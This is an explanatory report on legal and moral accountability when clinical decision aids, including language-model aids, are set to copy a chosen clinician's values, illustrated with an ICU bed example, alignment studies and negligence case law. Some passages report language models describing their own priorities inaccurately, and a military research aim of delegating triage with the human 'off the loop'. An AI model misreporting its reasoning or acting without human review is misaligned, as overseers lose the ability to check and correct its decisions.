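# Who is accountable when a decision aid is configured to mirror a chosen person's values

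## What is a decision aid that mirrors someone's values?

A clinical decision aid is software that uses information about a patient to recommend an action, such as ordering a scan, starting a drug or admitting one person before another. Some aids are short equations. Others run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and users can tell these models in plain words whose point of view to take. Researchers have also begun to build aids that copy the priorities of a particular clinician. If a patient is then harmed, it is harder to say who is accountable, because someone chose those priorities deliberately, and that person may be neither the treating doctor nor the company that wrote the software.

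The value setting is the part of a decision aid that determines how it trades one good against another, such as lives saved against years of life saved. The value source is the person or group whose values the aid copies. The chooser is whoever selects the value source or the setting, such as a hospital, a vendor, a clinician or the patient.

### Why competent clinicians disagree

A value setting matters only in value-dependent decisions, where more than one option is medically acceptable and the choice depends on what matters most. It isn't needed to decide whether to stop a severe bleed, for example.

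Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, asked 25 US physicians to make 50 decisions of this kind. Each case offered two recommendations that physician reviewers had accepted as plausible, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging the patient. Although every physician read the same facts, neither option won more than 70% of the votes in 24 of the 50 cases. The researchers built the cases around conflicts of values and recruited mainly through academic medical centres, so the figure doesn't show how often doctors disagree in ordinary practice.

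Intensive-care doctors differ in how they weigh the same facts about a patient. In *U.K. Intensivists’ Preferences for Patient Admission to ICU*, Bassford, Krucien and colleagues (2019) showed 303 senior intensive-care doctors pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which of the two should have priority. The descriptions varied eight factors, including age, the severity of other illnesses and the family's wishes. The doctors' choices followed four patterns: 33.2% decided mainly on age, 31% gave age relatively more weight than the other factors, 18.4% relied mostly on the family's views, and 17.4% weighed everything about equally. Specialty seems to matter too. In *Physicians’ Views and Agreement about Patient- and Context-Related Factors*, a study of 201 admission decisions, intensive-care doctors rated the patient's age as important in 19.4% of decisions, while internists (specialists in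 general adult medicine) did so in 40.8%.

Some of this disagreement may be about facts rather than values. As Bassford and colleagues point out, a doctor may use age as a stand-in for the capacity to recover, even when given better information. That doctor holds a belief about survival, which might be wrong. A colleague who thinks the young have a stronger claim to a bed is making a value judgment, but the two could fill in the questionnaire identically.

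### Factual errors and value choices

Decision analysis, a method that reached medicine in the 1950s, separates judgments of fact from judgments of value. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The analyst lists the options and their possible outcomes, estimates the probability of each outcome, and assigns it a utility, a number for how good or bad it would be. The best option is the one with the highest utility on average. The probabilities are claims about the world, but the utilities depend on whose values the analyst uses, and a patient's may differ from an insurer's.

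Yu and colleagues use the example of a 14-year-old boy, short but within the normal range, whose doctor is considering growth hormone. The doctor might weigh the rare side effects of two years of daily injections against little or no gain in height, while the boy might think even 2 cm is worth it. They gave the case to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and told it to respond first as the treating physician, then as the insurance company, then as the parents. Only the values the model was told to adopt changed between the three runs.

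A wrong survival estimate is a factual error that follow-up data can expose. Bassford and colleagues cite evidence that intensive-care doctors are too pessimistic about patients with chronic lung disease and heart failure, and *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients* describes professionals' survival estimates for the critically ill as only modestly accurate. Even with accurate estimates, deciding whom to treat first is a value choice, and follow-up data cannot show whether years of life should count for more than lives.

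The distinction between estimates and values is not exact, because values also shape what goes into the estimates. Yu and colleagues give the example of the standard equation for kidney function. Until 2021, guidelines told doctors to adjust it for race, because the adjustment made it more accurate against the reference test. Hospitals objected that it could delay Black patients' access to transplants, and a national task force recommended a new equation without race. Deciding how much accuracy to give up for fairness was a value choice, even though the equation looked like a measurement. The distinction is still useful for most purposes, and it matters legally because an expert witness can testify far more easily that a number was wrong than that a priority was.

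### One bed, two patients

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. A hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 34 | 71 |
| Chance of survival with the bed | 45% | 70% |
| Chance of survival without the bed | 25% | 35% |
| Gain in survival from the bed | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Further years of life if the patient survives | 40 | 10 |
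| Expected life-years gained from the bed | 0.20 × 40 = 8 | 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 |

If the aid is set to save the most lives, it recommends giving the bed to B, because that saves 0.35 lives on average, compared with 0.20 for A. If it is set to save the most life-years, it recommends A, because that saves 8 life-years on average, compared with 3.5 for B. Both calculations use the same survival figures and differ only in what they count.

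Each setting has serious defenders. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* describes saving the most lives as a principle that quite different ethical theories accept, some because everyone counts equally and others for reasons unrelated to adding up welfare. Saving the most life-years, an established alternative in plans for rationing ventilators, tends to favour the young. Bassford and colleagues warn that doctors need to make their assumptions about age explicit and justify them, partly because of equality legislation.

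Someone might also take a position in between, such as not counting years beyond a certain number. With a ceiling of 15 years, A's gain shrinks to 3.0 life-years and B gets the bed. With a ceiling of 20 years, A's gain is 4.0 life-years and A gets the bed. The decision switches at 17.5 years. Few clinicians could say what their own ceiling is, but an aid that copied them would have to contain one or something equivalent.

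A factual error can lead to the same recommendation as a different value setting. If the aid puts B's chance of survival with the bed at 50% when the true figure is 70%, B's gain drops to 0.15, below A's 0.20, and an aid with the lives setting recommends A. The life-years setting recommends A too, but from correct figures. Anyone who later wants to know why B did not get the bed cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether the cause was the error or the setting.

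Saving more lives and saving more life-years conflict in the case of A and B, but they don't conflict everywhere. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) tested several rationing protocols on the records of 3,707 admissions in which adults had needed a ventilator. The protocols that saved more lives also tended to save more life-years. With one ventilator for every two patients, ranking by age band saved about 29 more lives per thousand patients than chance allocation, and about 3,400 more life-years. A hospital that looked only at its yearly totals might therefore conclude that the choice of setting hardly matters, even though it decides whether A or B gets the bed.

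### Who takes part

Aids that copy a chosen person are still mostly research projects. In the Moment, a programme of the US military's research agency DARPA, began with battlefield triage. Its launch notice, DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), describes difficult decisions as those on which trusted decision-makers disagree and no right answer exists. The programme planned to show triage professionals decisions made by a human, by an algorithm with knowledge of key human attributes and by an algorithm without it. The professionals would not know which was which, and would be asked which decision-maker they would delegate to. Turek (2024), who managed the programme, likewise defines trust as the willingness to delegate. This definition is awkward for accountability, because delegating a decision makes it unclear who made it.

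Other projects use ordinary language models. *ALIGN* (2025) uses prompts to steer a model towards attributes such as fairness or risk aversion in triage. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models choose which of two patients should get the next available appointment. He treated the choices of a single clinician, himself, as the correct answers.

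A decision aid favors some values over others even if nobody has configured it. Chandak and colleagues ran their 50 cases ten times through each of twelve language models. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, including many on which the physicians disagreed. Most of the models fell within the range of individual doctors. Four fell outside it, including OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and gave the patient's autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physician panel as a whole. A hospital that installs such a model without changing the settings adopts its ranking of values, perhaps without knowing it. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) calls the values inside clinical language models opaque to both physicians and patients.

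Several parties may therefore have had a hand in a single recommendation:

- The developer builds the model and decides which settings are possible.
- The vendor sells or licenses the aid. Often this is the same company as the developer.
- The hospital buys the aid, installs it and decides where staff will use it.
- The chooser selects the value source or the setting.
- The value source supplies the values, knowingly or not.
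- The treating clinician sees the recommendation and decides what to do with it. An aid that works like this is advisory software. If the output takes effect without a clinician's review of the individual case, the aid is autonomous software.
- The patient lives with the result, or does not survive it.

One person can fill more than one of these roles. Kohane designed his experiment and was also its value source. A patient whose own wishes guide the aid is the value source and may also be the chooser. The chooser may also have money at stake. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of a 2026 article by Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues, describes a 60-year-old man with back pain. An aid shaped by a hospital that is paid per service recommends a scan, while an aid tuned by an insurer recommends waiting. Both recommendations are clinically defensible. The article proposes a label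 to tell clinicians which way an aid leans.

In the bed example, suppose the hospital has configured its aid to copy a respected senior colleague who counts life-years. The treating clinician follows the recommendation, A gets the bed and B dies. The clinician did not choose the setting, the senior colleague never saw B, the hospital chose among options that a vendor offered, and the vendor will reply that the software worked as the hospital configured it. An accountability gap exists if nobody answers for a harm, or if the wrong party does.

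### What it means to answer for a harm

Being accountable for B's death could mean several things. Legal liability, in the sense that matters most here, is an obligation to pay compensation, which a court imposes after a claim by the patient or the family. Professional discipline concerns a person's licence. State medical boards in the United States, and the General Medical Council and its tribunals in England, can restrict or end a doctor's right to practise. They can act even when no patient was hurt, but they do not compensate the family and have no such power over a software company. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and no institution can settle that conclusively. The senior colleague might reasonably feel some moral responsibility for B's death even if no court would order her to pay any compensation.

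Most claims against clinicians and hospitals are for negligence. The claimant must prove four elements, which FindLaw's *What Are the Elements of Negligence?* lists as duty, breach, causation and damages.

1. Duty: the defendant owed the injured person a legal obligation to take care, as a doctor does to a patient.
2. Breach: the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, the level of care that the law requires.
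3. Causation: the breach brought about the injury, which is hard to prove for someone like B, who might well have died even with the bed.
4. Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a claimant in a US product liability case generally has to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. The claimant does not have to show that the seller was careless. It is less certain whether a decision aid counts as a product, because courts have hesitated to extend these rules to something as intangible as software.

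That hesitation is one finding of *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024), which searched 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, in medicine and outside it. The medical claims concerned either defective software for managing care or resources, physicians who relied on software when they made care decisions, or faulty software inside medical devices. Patients sued developers, hospitals and physicians, and a contract between hospital and developer could shift the cost from one to the other. The complaint was typically about an error, such as a misleading screen or a false "normal" result. The bed example, with correct survival figures, involves no such error. No court appears to have ruled on a deliberately chosen value setting, so any account of how negligence or product liability would apply to one is an inference from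 cases about errors, not settled law.

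## How are one person's values put into a model, and how faithfully?

In the bed example, the hospital wanted its aid to copy a senior colleague who counts life-years. Somebody has to express that colleague's values as a setting the software can use, such as a number, a written instruction or a file of the colleague's past decisions. The setting may misdescribe the colleague, or the aid may not follow the setting. Most published tests check only whether the aid follows the setting, because checking the description requires consulting the person again.

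### Thresholds and weights

The simplest value setting is an alert threshold. A tool estimates the risk that a patient has some condition and alerts the clinician if the risk is above a fixed level. Where that level should lie depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Suppose the patient's risk is p, a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F. Staying silent then costs p × M on average, and alerting costs (1 − p) × F. Alerting is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which works out as:

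p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alert threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A patient with an estimated risk of 15% therefore sets off an alert in a hospital that chose nine but not in one that chose four.

A hospital can get this ratio from a person without asking about harm. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. Her threshold is 10%, so she treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, the values come from a patient who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below it.

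The same method also scores a tool's record. The score, called net benefit, is the number of true alerts minus p/(1 − p) times the number of false alerts, all divided by the number of patients, where p is the chosen threshold. Suppose a hypothetical tool finds 40 cancers and raises 180 false alerts in 1,000 patients. For the doctor, each false alert counts one ninth as much as a cancer found, so the score is 40 − 20 = 20 per thousand patients. For the man, each counts a quarter as much, so the score is 40 − 45 = −5 per thousand, which means that by his values the tool does more harm than good.

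A threshold expresses the intended value only if the risk estimates are right. If a tool reports 10% for patients whose true risk is 5%, a 10% threshold in effect treats a miss as nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, rather than the intended nine. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, found that language models ranked emergency patients well by risk but that most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities. They propose that a hospital review a sample of its own cases to find, for each model, the threshold that best delivers the ratio its clinicians want. Two hospitals with the same values might therefore use different thresholds.

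Weights can handle more than two kinds of outcome. In the bed example, the ceiling on life-years works like a weight, because someone enters 15 or 20 and the aid calculates the result. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model list the options in a case and the attributes that bear on them, weight the attributes, drop the trivial ones and choose the option with the highest total. A reviewer can inspect the weights afterwards, but the model assigns them itself from an instruction such as "put fairness first". A clinician who wanted her own weights in the aid would still have to check every one.

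### Describing a priority in words

Few clinicians could write down their weights, so some developers describe the priority in a prompt instead. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, introduced the Medical Triage Alignment dataset to test this. Cognitive scientists wrote its 62 scenarios so that the possible answers would show a high or a low level of one of six attributes:

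- Protocol focus: keeping to the rule even when an exception looks sensible.
- Fairness: treating people alike whatever their group, status or past actions.
- Risk aversion: preferring the action with the smaller gap between its best and worst outcomes, even if it is somewhat worse on average.
- Continuing care: staying with the current patient instead of switching to a new one.
- Moral desert: favouring patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries.
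- Utilitarianism: saving the most people, even if that means rationing care for patients whom treatment is unlikely to help.

The prompt defines one attribute and describes what a high or low level of it looks like. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, Hu and colleagues ran each scenario five times with the prompt for the target level and five times with the prompt for the opposite level. They counted each of the first five answers as a vote for the option it chose and each of the other five as a vote against. With this method, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, a small open model, rose from about 50% to 83% for high targets and 86% for low ones. The accuracy of Falcon 7B, another small model, fell from about 61% to 47% for high targets and rose only from 39% to 49% for low ones.

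*ALIGN*, which came from the same company, Kitware, reran the dataset on later models using prompts alone. Mean accuracy was 75.0% for Mistral 7B, 65.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, 75.3% for Qwen2.5 32B and 74.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. Kaleido, a model that rates how far a given value bears on a situation, reached 82.6% in its largest version. Each scenario counts once with a high target and once with a low one, so a model that ignores the target gives the same answer both times and scores 50%. A score of 75% is therefore halfway between ignoring the target and following it perfectly. Some scores for single attributes also rest on very few scenarios. Protocol focus has three, so one different answer moves its score by about 17 points.

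In one *ALIGN* scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop him, and the thief has the worse injuries. Without a target, Mistral 7B chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. With the same medical facts and the target set to high moral desert, it chose the other person, citing "moral merit". An aid can evidently follow its setting exactly and still recommend something that many clinicians would refuse to do.

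Chen and colleagues later reported frequent errors in the original 62 scenarios, corrected them, and expanded the set to 200. On the new set, GPT-4o matched 88% of the high targets but only 22% of the low ones when it answered without intermediate reasoning. With DecisionFlow, those figures rose to 90.5% and 68%. The model seems to lean towards the high end by default, and a person whose priorities differ from a model's defaults is probably harder to copy than one whose priorities match them.

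"High" and "low" are also crude descriptions of a person. In a poster on military triage, Kitware (2025) cites the lack of fine control as one reason it changed its method. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) tests the newer version, in which the target is a number between zero and one. The language model scores each option on the attribute, and a simple formula picks the option closest to the target. Suppose the target for moral desert is 0.4, and the model scores treating the thief first at 0.2 and treating the other person first at 0.9. The distances are 0.2 and 0.5, so the aid recommends treating the thief first. Anyone reviewing the decision can see both the scores and the target.

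### In the Moment

The correct answers in the triage dataset came from the people who wrote the scenarios. DARPA's In the Moment programme went further and measured the values of working medics. Its design borrowed an idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ, so developers accept an algorithm's outline if it falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. DARPA planned to compare triage decisions in the same way and turn the comparison into an alignment score between a particular person and an algorithm. The score was meant to predict whether that person would delegate to the algorithm.

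DARPA (2023) assigned the measurement of human attributes to Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology, the algorithms to Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research, and the evaluation to CACI. So even in a research project, the companies that described the person whose values were used did not build the aid.

The evaluation team set out its results in undated slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The team recruited 75 military medical staff, 52 of them combat medics, and reported on 64. It used four attributes:

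- merit focus, which resembles moral desert
- affiliation focus, the tendency to put one's own unit first
- personal safety
- search or stay, the choice between looking for more casualties and treating the present ones

Each participant first answered scenarios that measured these attributes. The team then picked the alignment targets closest to and furthest from the participant. The participant saw decisions from an aid set to each target and from a baseline aid with no target, and rated how much they trusted each decision-maker.

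Trust rose only weakly with alignment (the correlation was about 0.22, which corresponds to roughly 5% of the variation in trust). When participants had to delegate to either the aligned aid or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Deciding for themselves was not an option, so this doesn't show that medics would rather delegate. More reassuringly for anyone who wants to copy a person, the attribute scores also predicted behaviour in a virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which participants treated casualties.

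The attributes are awkward ones to copy, because a faithful copy of a medic who favours her own unit will do the same. A hospital that copied its senior colleague in this way would get the values she acts on, which may not be the ones she would defend to a patient's family.

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the phase that began in April 2025 extended the work to cybersecurity, where the trade-offs are between keeping data confidential, intact and available. DARPA had planned to move on to mass-casualty events in phase 2. Kitware describes the new aim as delegation with the human "off the loop", and it aims to raise the preference for aligned over baseline systems from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) treats trust as the central measure. This kind of trust is weak evidence of quality, because people who prefer an aid that decides as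 they would may share its mistakes.

Matching someone's decisions also differs from matching their reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates the two by giving each participant three AI advisers built from their own values: one that matches both their decision and their reasons, one that matches only the decision, and one that matches only the reasons. This matters for a clinical aid because two people with different reasons can agree for a long time. A doctor who counts lives and a doctor who counts life-years would give the same answer whenever the younger patient also gains more from the bed, so a sample of only such cases could not show which doctor the aid had copied.

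### Learning from one doctor's choices

Someone who can't describe her priorities can still give a model examples of her decisions. Kohane tested this in July 2024 with three leading models of the time. GPT-4o generated 1,800 short patient descriptions, from which he drew 200 random pairs. He marked each pair as easy or hard and decided which patient a primary care doctor should see first. Each model then made the same 200 decisions three times. Next he gave the models his decisions on 100 other pairs, told them to generalise from these, and had them decide the original 200 pairs three more times.

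He measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two sets of decisions agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. To sum up the effect of the examples he proposed the Alignment Compliance Index (ACI):

ACI = (C after − C before) + λ × (P after − P before)

C is a model's average agreement with the physician, and P is the average agreement between the model's own runs. The factor λ sets how much this repeatability counts, and Kohane used λ = 1.

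| | GPT-4o | Gemini Advanced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the physician, before examples | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Agreement with the physician, after examples | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Agreement between runs, before examples | −0.14 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Agreement between runs, after examples | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| ACI | 0.42 | −0.34 | −0.37 |

The examples improved GPT-4o's score by 0.09 and made the other two models worse. GPT-4o's gain was smaller than the spread between its three runs, so it may have been due to chance. On the hard pairs, where values presumably mattered most, no model scored above 0.11 after seeing the examples.

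One weakness of the index is that a high score can mean a model has become consistently unlike its value source. In another of his tests, Kohane instructed the models to choose whichever patient stood to gain more quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that combines length and quality of life. GPT-4o's agreement with him fell from 0.17 to 0.09, but its three runs became identical, and its ACI was 1.07, the highest in the study. Reporting agreement and consistency separately would be safer.

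Another test used 20 pairs of patients from groups of clearly different severity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with Kohane on every pair, both before and after alignment with 81 examples. He then changed the standard so that anyone with eye pain came first. Claude's agreement dropped to 0.31 and stayed there after alignment. Its earlier perfect score had come from a ranking it already had, and it had learned nothing from the examples. Someone who saw only that score might have concluded that the setting worked.

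These results are from 2024 models. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes a much larger, international collection of clinical decisions across many settings.

Fine-tuning also uses examples, but it changes the model's internal parameters instead of adding text to the prompt. It usually takes far more data than one person could supply. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 7,034 examples in which physicians had corrected the criteria for a good answer, and condensed them into 119 general principles. That gives a model a profession's shared standards rather than one colleague's priorities. A hospital could train on its own records instead, but better test scores may not satisfy its clinicians. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025) compared several training methods with in-context examples on more than 8,000 treatment records,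 and found that benchmark performance did not match how interpretable clinicians found the output.

Another drawback of learning from past decisions, whether the examples go into a prompt or into training, is that the aid may learn a doctor's factual mistakes, such as undue pessimism about survival, along with her priorities. A threshold or an explicit weight keeps her priorities separate from those mistakes. After fine-tuning, nobody can identify a line in a file as the value setting.

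### What newer models do with a stated setting

More recent tests are narrower than Kohane's and check whether a model acts on a prompt that states how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. From both answers for many patients, they could estimate the relative weight of misses and false alarms that best explained the model's choices. For instance, a model that diagnoses illness only when its own probability estimate is high is acting as if false alarms were serious.

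They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. Stating a ratio usually moved the decisions in the right direction, but often too little or too far. The decisions moved the wrong way in 12.5% of the settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The models were also poor at describing their own priorities: when the researchers asked a model what costs it would use, its decisions fitted those costs in only 24% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and on how they asked.

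The emergency study by Yamin and colleagues, from July 2026, had better results with stronger models. It used 1,248 versions of written emergency cases. It also used seven ratios for how serious a miss is compared with an unnecessary referral, from a hundred times less serious to a hundred times more. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely even with minimal reasoning, and the DeepSeek V4 models did so when they could reason first. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted when reasoning was reduced or switched off.

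The same study re-examined ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had caught only 48% of emergencies in an earlier test. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, could tell urgent cases from others quite well. When the prompt described a miss as five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies the model caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Much of the failure therefore seems to have come from a value setting that nobody had stated, rather than from a lack of medical skill. The setting doesn't explain all of it, because even after allowing for it, the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's risk estimates would predict.

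A person's priorities are more complicated than a single cost ratio. Chandak and colleagues regard it as an open question whether models can take on a different set of clinical values on demand. When they reversed the ethically important details of their cases, the models changed their recommendations only 23% of the time, compared with 3% when they reran the same case. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* similarly reports that models acknowledged patients' stated wishes without adjusting their recommendations to match. The evidence so far supports some confidence that a capable model can follow a stated ratio, but much less confidence that it can decide as a named colleague would.

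### What the measurements could show in a dispute

Suppose B's family sues and the hospital answers that its aid did not behave as configured. Measurements like these could help show whether the aid departed from its stated setting, but whether a departure makes the software legally defective is a separate question. No court appears to have considered such measurements in a case like this, so we can only infer how a judge would receive them.

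An expert could run the aid on a large set of cases, work out the ratio it applied and compare that with the ratio on file. If the ratio on file is nine to one but the decisions fit a ratio of three to one, the aid was in effect using a threshold of 25% instead of 10%, and would have failed to alert for a patient with a 15% risk. One decision is not enough to show this, because many ratios would explain it.

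The test requires running the same aid. Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce ChatGPT Health exactly, because they could no longer access the version that missed the emergencies and its instructions had never been published. Better records are possible. *ALIGN* logs the configuration, fixes the random seed and always takes the model's most likely output, so the same case should give the same answer later. The aid's own explanation is a poor substitute for such a record, because models described their own priorities badly. Kohane asked his three models afterwards which ethical principles they had used, but cautions that their answers don't reveal which principles, if any, informed the decisions.

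An expert might also want to know whether B lost the bed because of a factual error or because of the setting. With explicit arithmetic, the expert can correct the survival figure and run the case again. If the bed now goes to B, the error decided the outcome; otherwise, the setting did. The result is harder to interpret with a language model. In the diagnostic study by Yamin and colleagues, giving a model the correct probability also changed the ratio it appeared to apply. A switch to B might therefore come from the corrected figure or from a change in priorities that the correction caused.

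The person whose values are being modeled may also be inconsistent. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had people choose between the same pairs of kidney patients on ten occasions over two weeks. Their answers changed enough that the paper warned that tools built on them could misrepresent what people value. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that models trained on participants whose answers were unstable made more errors as time passed.

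A person's inconsistency limits how faithfully a model can copy her values. Suppose, for illustration, that the senior colleague gives her settled answer nine times in ten and the opposite answer otherwise. If she sees the same case twice, her two answers will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and even a perfect copy of her settled views will match her only 90% of the time. Kohane did not test whether he would repeat his own choices, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement in his study came from the models rather than from his own inconsistency. A hospital that expects to defend its copy of a colleague would need her answers to the same cases on several dates, including some close to the disputed decision.

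## When is a clinician negligent for following or rejecting the aid?

Suppose the aid works as the hospital configured it. The treating clinician follows its recommendation, A gets the bed and B dies. If B's family sues the clinician for negligence, they have to prove that her decision fell below the standard of care. Judges and juries work out that standard from what other doctors do or would accept, so the hospital's choice of setting does not define it.

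### How courts set the standard of care

In most negligence cases, common practice is only evidence of what care is reasonable because, as the US judge Learned Hand reasoned in 1932, a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new equipment. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, describes how US courts came to treat doctors more favourably, holding that a doctor who followed customary practice was not negligent. The courts thought lay jurors should not condemn a practice that physicians widely follow, and they trusted physicians to put patients ahead of income. Nebraska's Supreme Court still defined the standard by customary practice in 2018.

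Elsewhere, courts rely less on custom. By 2000, about 40% of states described the standard as reasonable care, which depends on what a reasonable physician would have done. Even in states that keep the customary test, trial judges often let experts testify that care was or was not acceptable without asking what most doctors do. Peters points out that patients vary and that few experts know what share of their colleagues would have acted as the defendant did. Custom is even harder to establish when a decision depends on values. The physicians in the study by Chandak and colleagues were so divided that an expert would often have had no clear custom to describe.

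In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. A restatement summarises the law of the states and suggests improvements, but it does not bind a state's courts unless they adopt it. The test in Section 5 is whether similar providers in similar circumstances would regard the defendant's care, skill and knowledge as competent. Common practice still counts as evidence, but a jury may find it obsolete.

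The drafters argued over how much weight to give customary practice. An early draft presumed that it met the standard, and patients' lawyers objected. The January 2024 compromise describes prevailing practice as usually competent but makes the opinion of other professionals decisive. Peters, who advised the drafters and supports the change, expects that sometimes more than one school of thought will be acceptable. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) cautions that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

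The burden of proof also favours the clinician. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026) explains that a patient must show that the doctor failed to meet any acceptable standard, not just that she departed from one of them. In Hall's example, a doctor tells a low-risk woman that she does not need a mammogram every year, and twenty months after her last scan the woman learns that she has stage 3 breast cancer. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, recommends a mammogram every two years, and under section 6(b) of the restatement, evidence that the doctor followed that recommendation is enough to get her defence to a jury. But a patient who can point only to the American Cancer Society's advice to screen every year, with no expert witness, has not made a case.

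Two lawyers who represent patients, Stewart and Peck, consider this one-sided. Hall replies that it follows from the patient's burden of proof. He helped draft the rule he is defending, but his reasoning seems sound wherever doctors actually accept several approaches. By that reasoning, B's family could not prove negligence solely by citing a guideline that tells hospitals to save the most lives.

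English courts give doctors similar discretion. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes the two leading cases. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient given neither a relaxant drug nor manual restraint was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy. Doctors disagreed about these precautions at the time. The court held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, and the patient lost.

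*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) made clear that expert opinion supporting a clinician's practice must have a logical basis, and that the experts must have weighed the practice's risks against its benefits. Guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, carry weight as evidence on both points.

In the United States, each side hires its own experts, while German judges rely more on independent ones. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that German courts routinely appoint a medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether the doctor breached the standard of care.

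### Two schools of thought

Some US states recognise a defence for a doctor who follows one side of a professional dispute. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania gave a leading statement of it in *Jones v. Chidester* (1992). A surgeon had used a tourniquet while operating on Billy Jones's leg, and Jones later had nerve damage and a dropped foot. Experts disagreed about whether the technique was acceptable. The trial judge told the jury that the surgeon was not liable merely for choosing a treatment that a "reputable and respected" body of experts supported, and the jury found for the surgeon.

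The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because that test was too lenient. It held that a doctor has a complete defence only if "a considerable number" of recognised and respected professionals in the field, not necessarily a majority, advocate the treatment.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania declined to say how many doctors make up a "considerable number". It left defendants to prove through experts that enough doctors support their choice, though it added that this should not be burdensome. In an earlier case, an expert conceded that a "small respected body" of doctors would have delayed antibiotics as the defendants did, but that was not enough. Arizona and Florida require only a respectable minority, so the same choice could be defensible in Florida but not in Pennsylvania.

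The defence covers the choice of a treatment, not carelessness in carrying it out. It also depends on the doctor having the facts right. The trial judge in *Jones* told the jury that an error of judgment is excusable only if the doctor had obtained a complete and accurate factual basis for it. Suppose an aid with the lives setting recommends A only because it underestimates B's chance of survival, and the clinician follows it. A court might well refuse her the defence, even if colleagues who count life-years would also have chosen A, because she was trying to save the most lives and had the wrong figures.

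A clinician who trusts an aid's wrong result may face a negligence claim. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a 2023 case that Mello and Guha describe, physicians relied on a heart-screening program that had wrongly classed a young adult as normal despite a family history of heart defects. The patient died weeks later. The court allowed the claim to go to trial on the allegation that the physicians should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves.

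If the figures are correct, a clinician who gives the bed to A would need the support of enough colleagues. Philosophers who favour life-years would not count, because the test concerns professionals in the field. The survey by Bassford and colleagues is more useful, because a third of the doctors chose mainly on age, and that is probably a considerable number. Favouring the young isn't quite the same as counting life-years, though, so an expert would still have to testify that colleagues accept the second method.

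B's situation also differs from Billy Jones's because Jones's surgeon chose between ways of treating one patient, whereas B went without a bed so that someone else could have it. B's family might argue that no school of medicine considers this good treatment for B. The likely answer is that the standard depends on the circumstances, which under the restatement include local medical resources. With only one bed, any doctor would have had to leave one of the two patients without it. A court would therefore probably judge the triage decision as a whole, although this is an inference.

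### The table by Price, Gerke and Cohen
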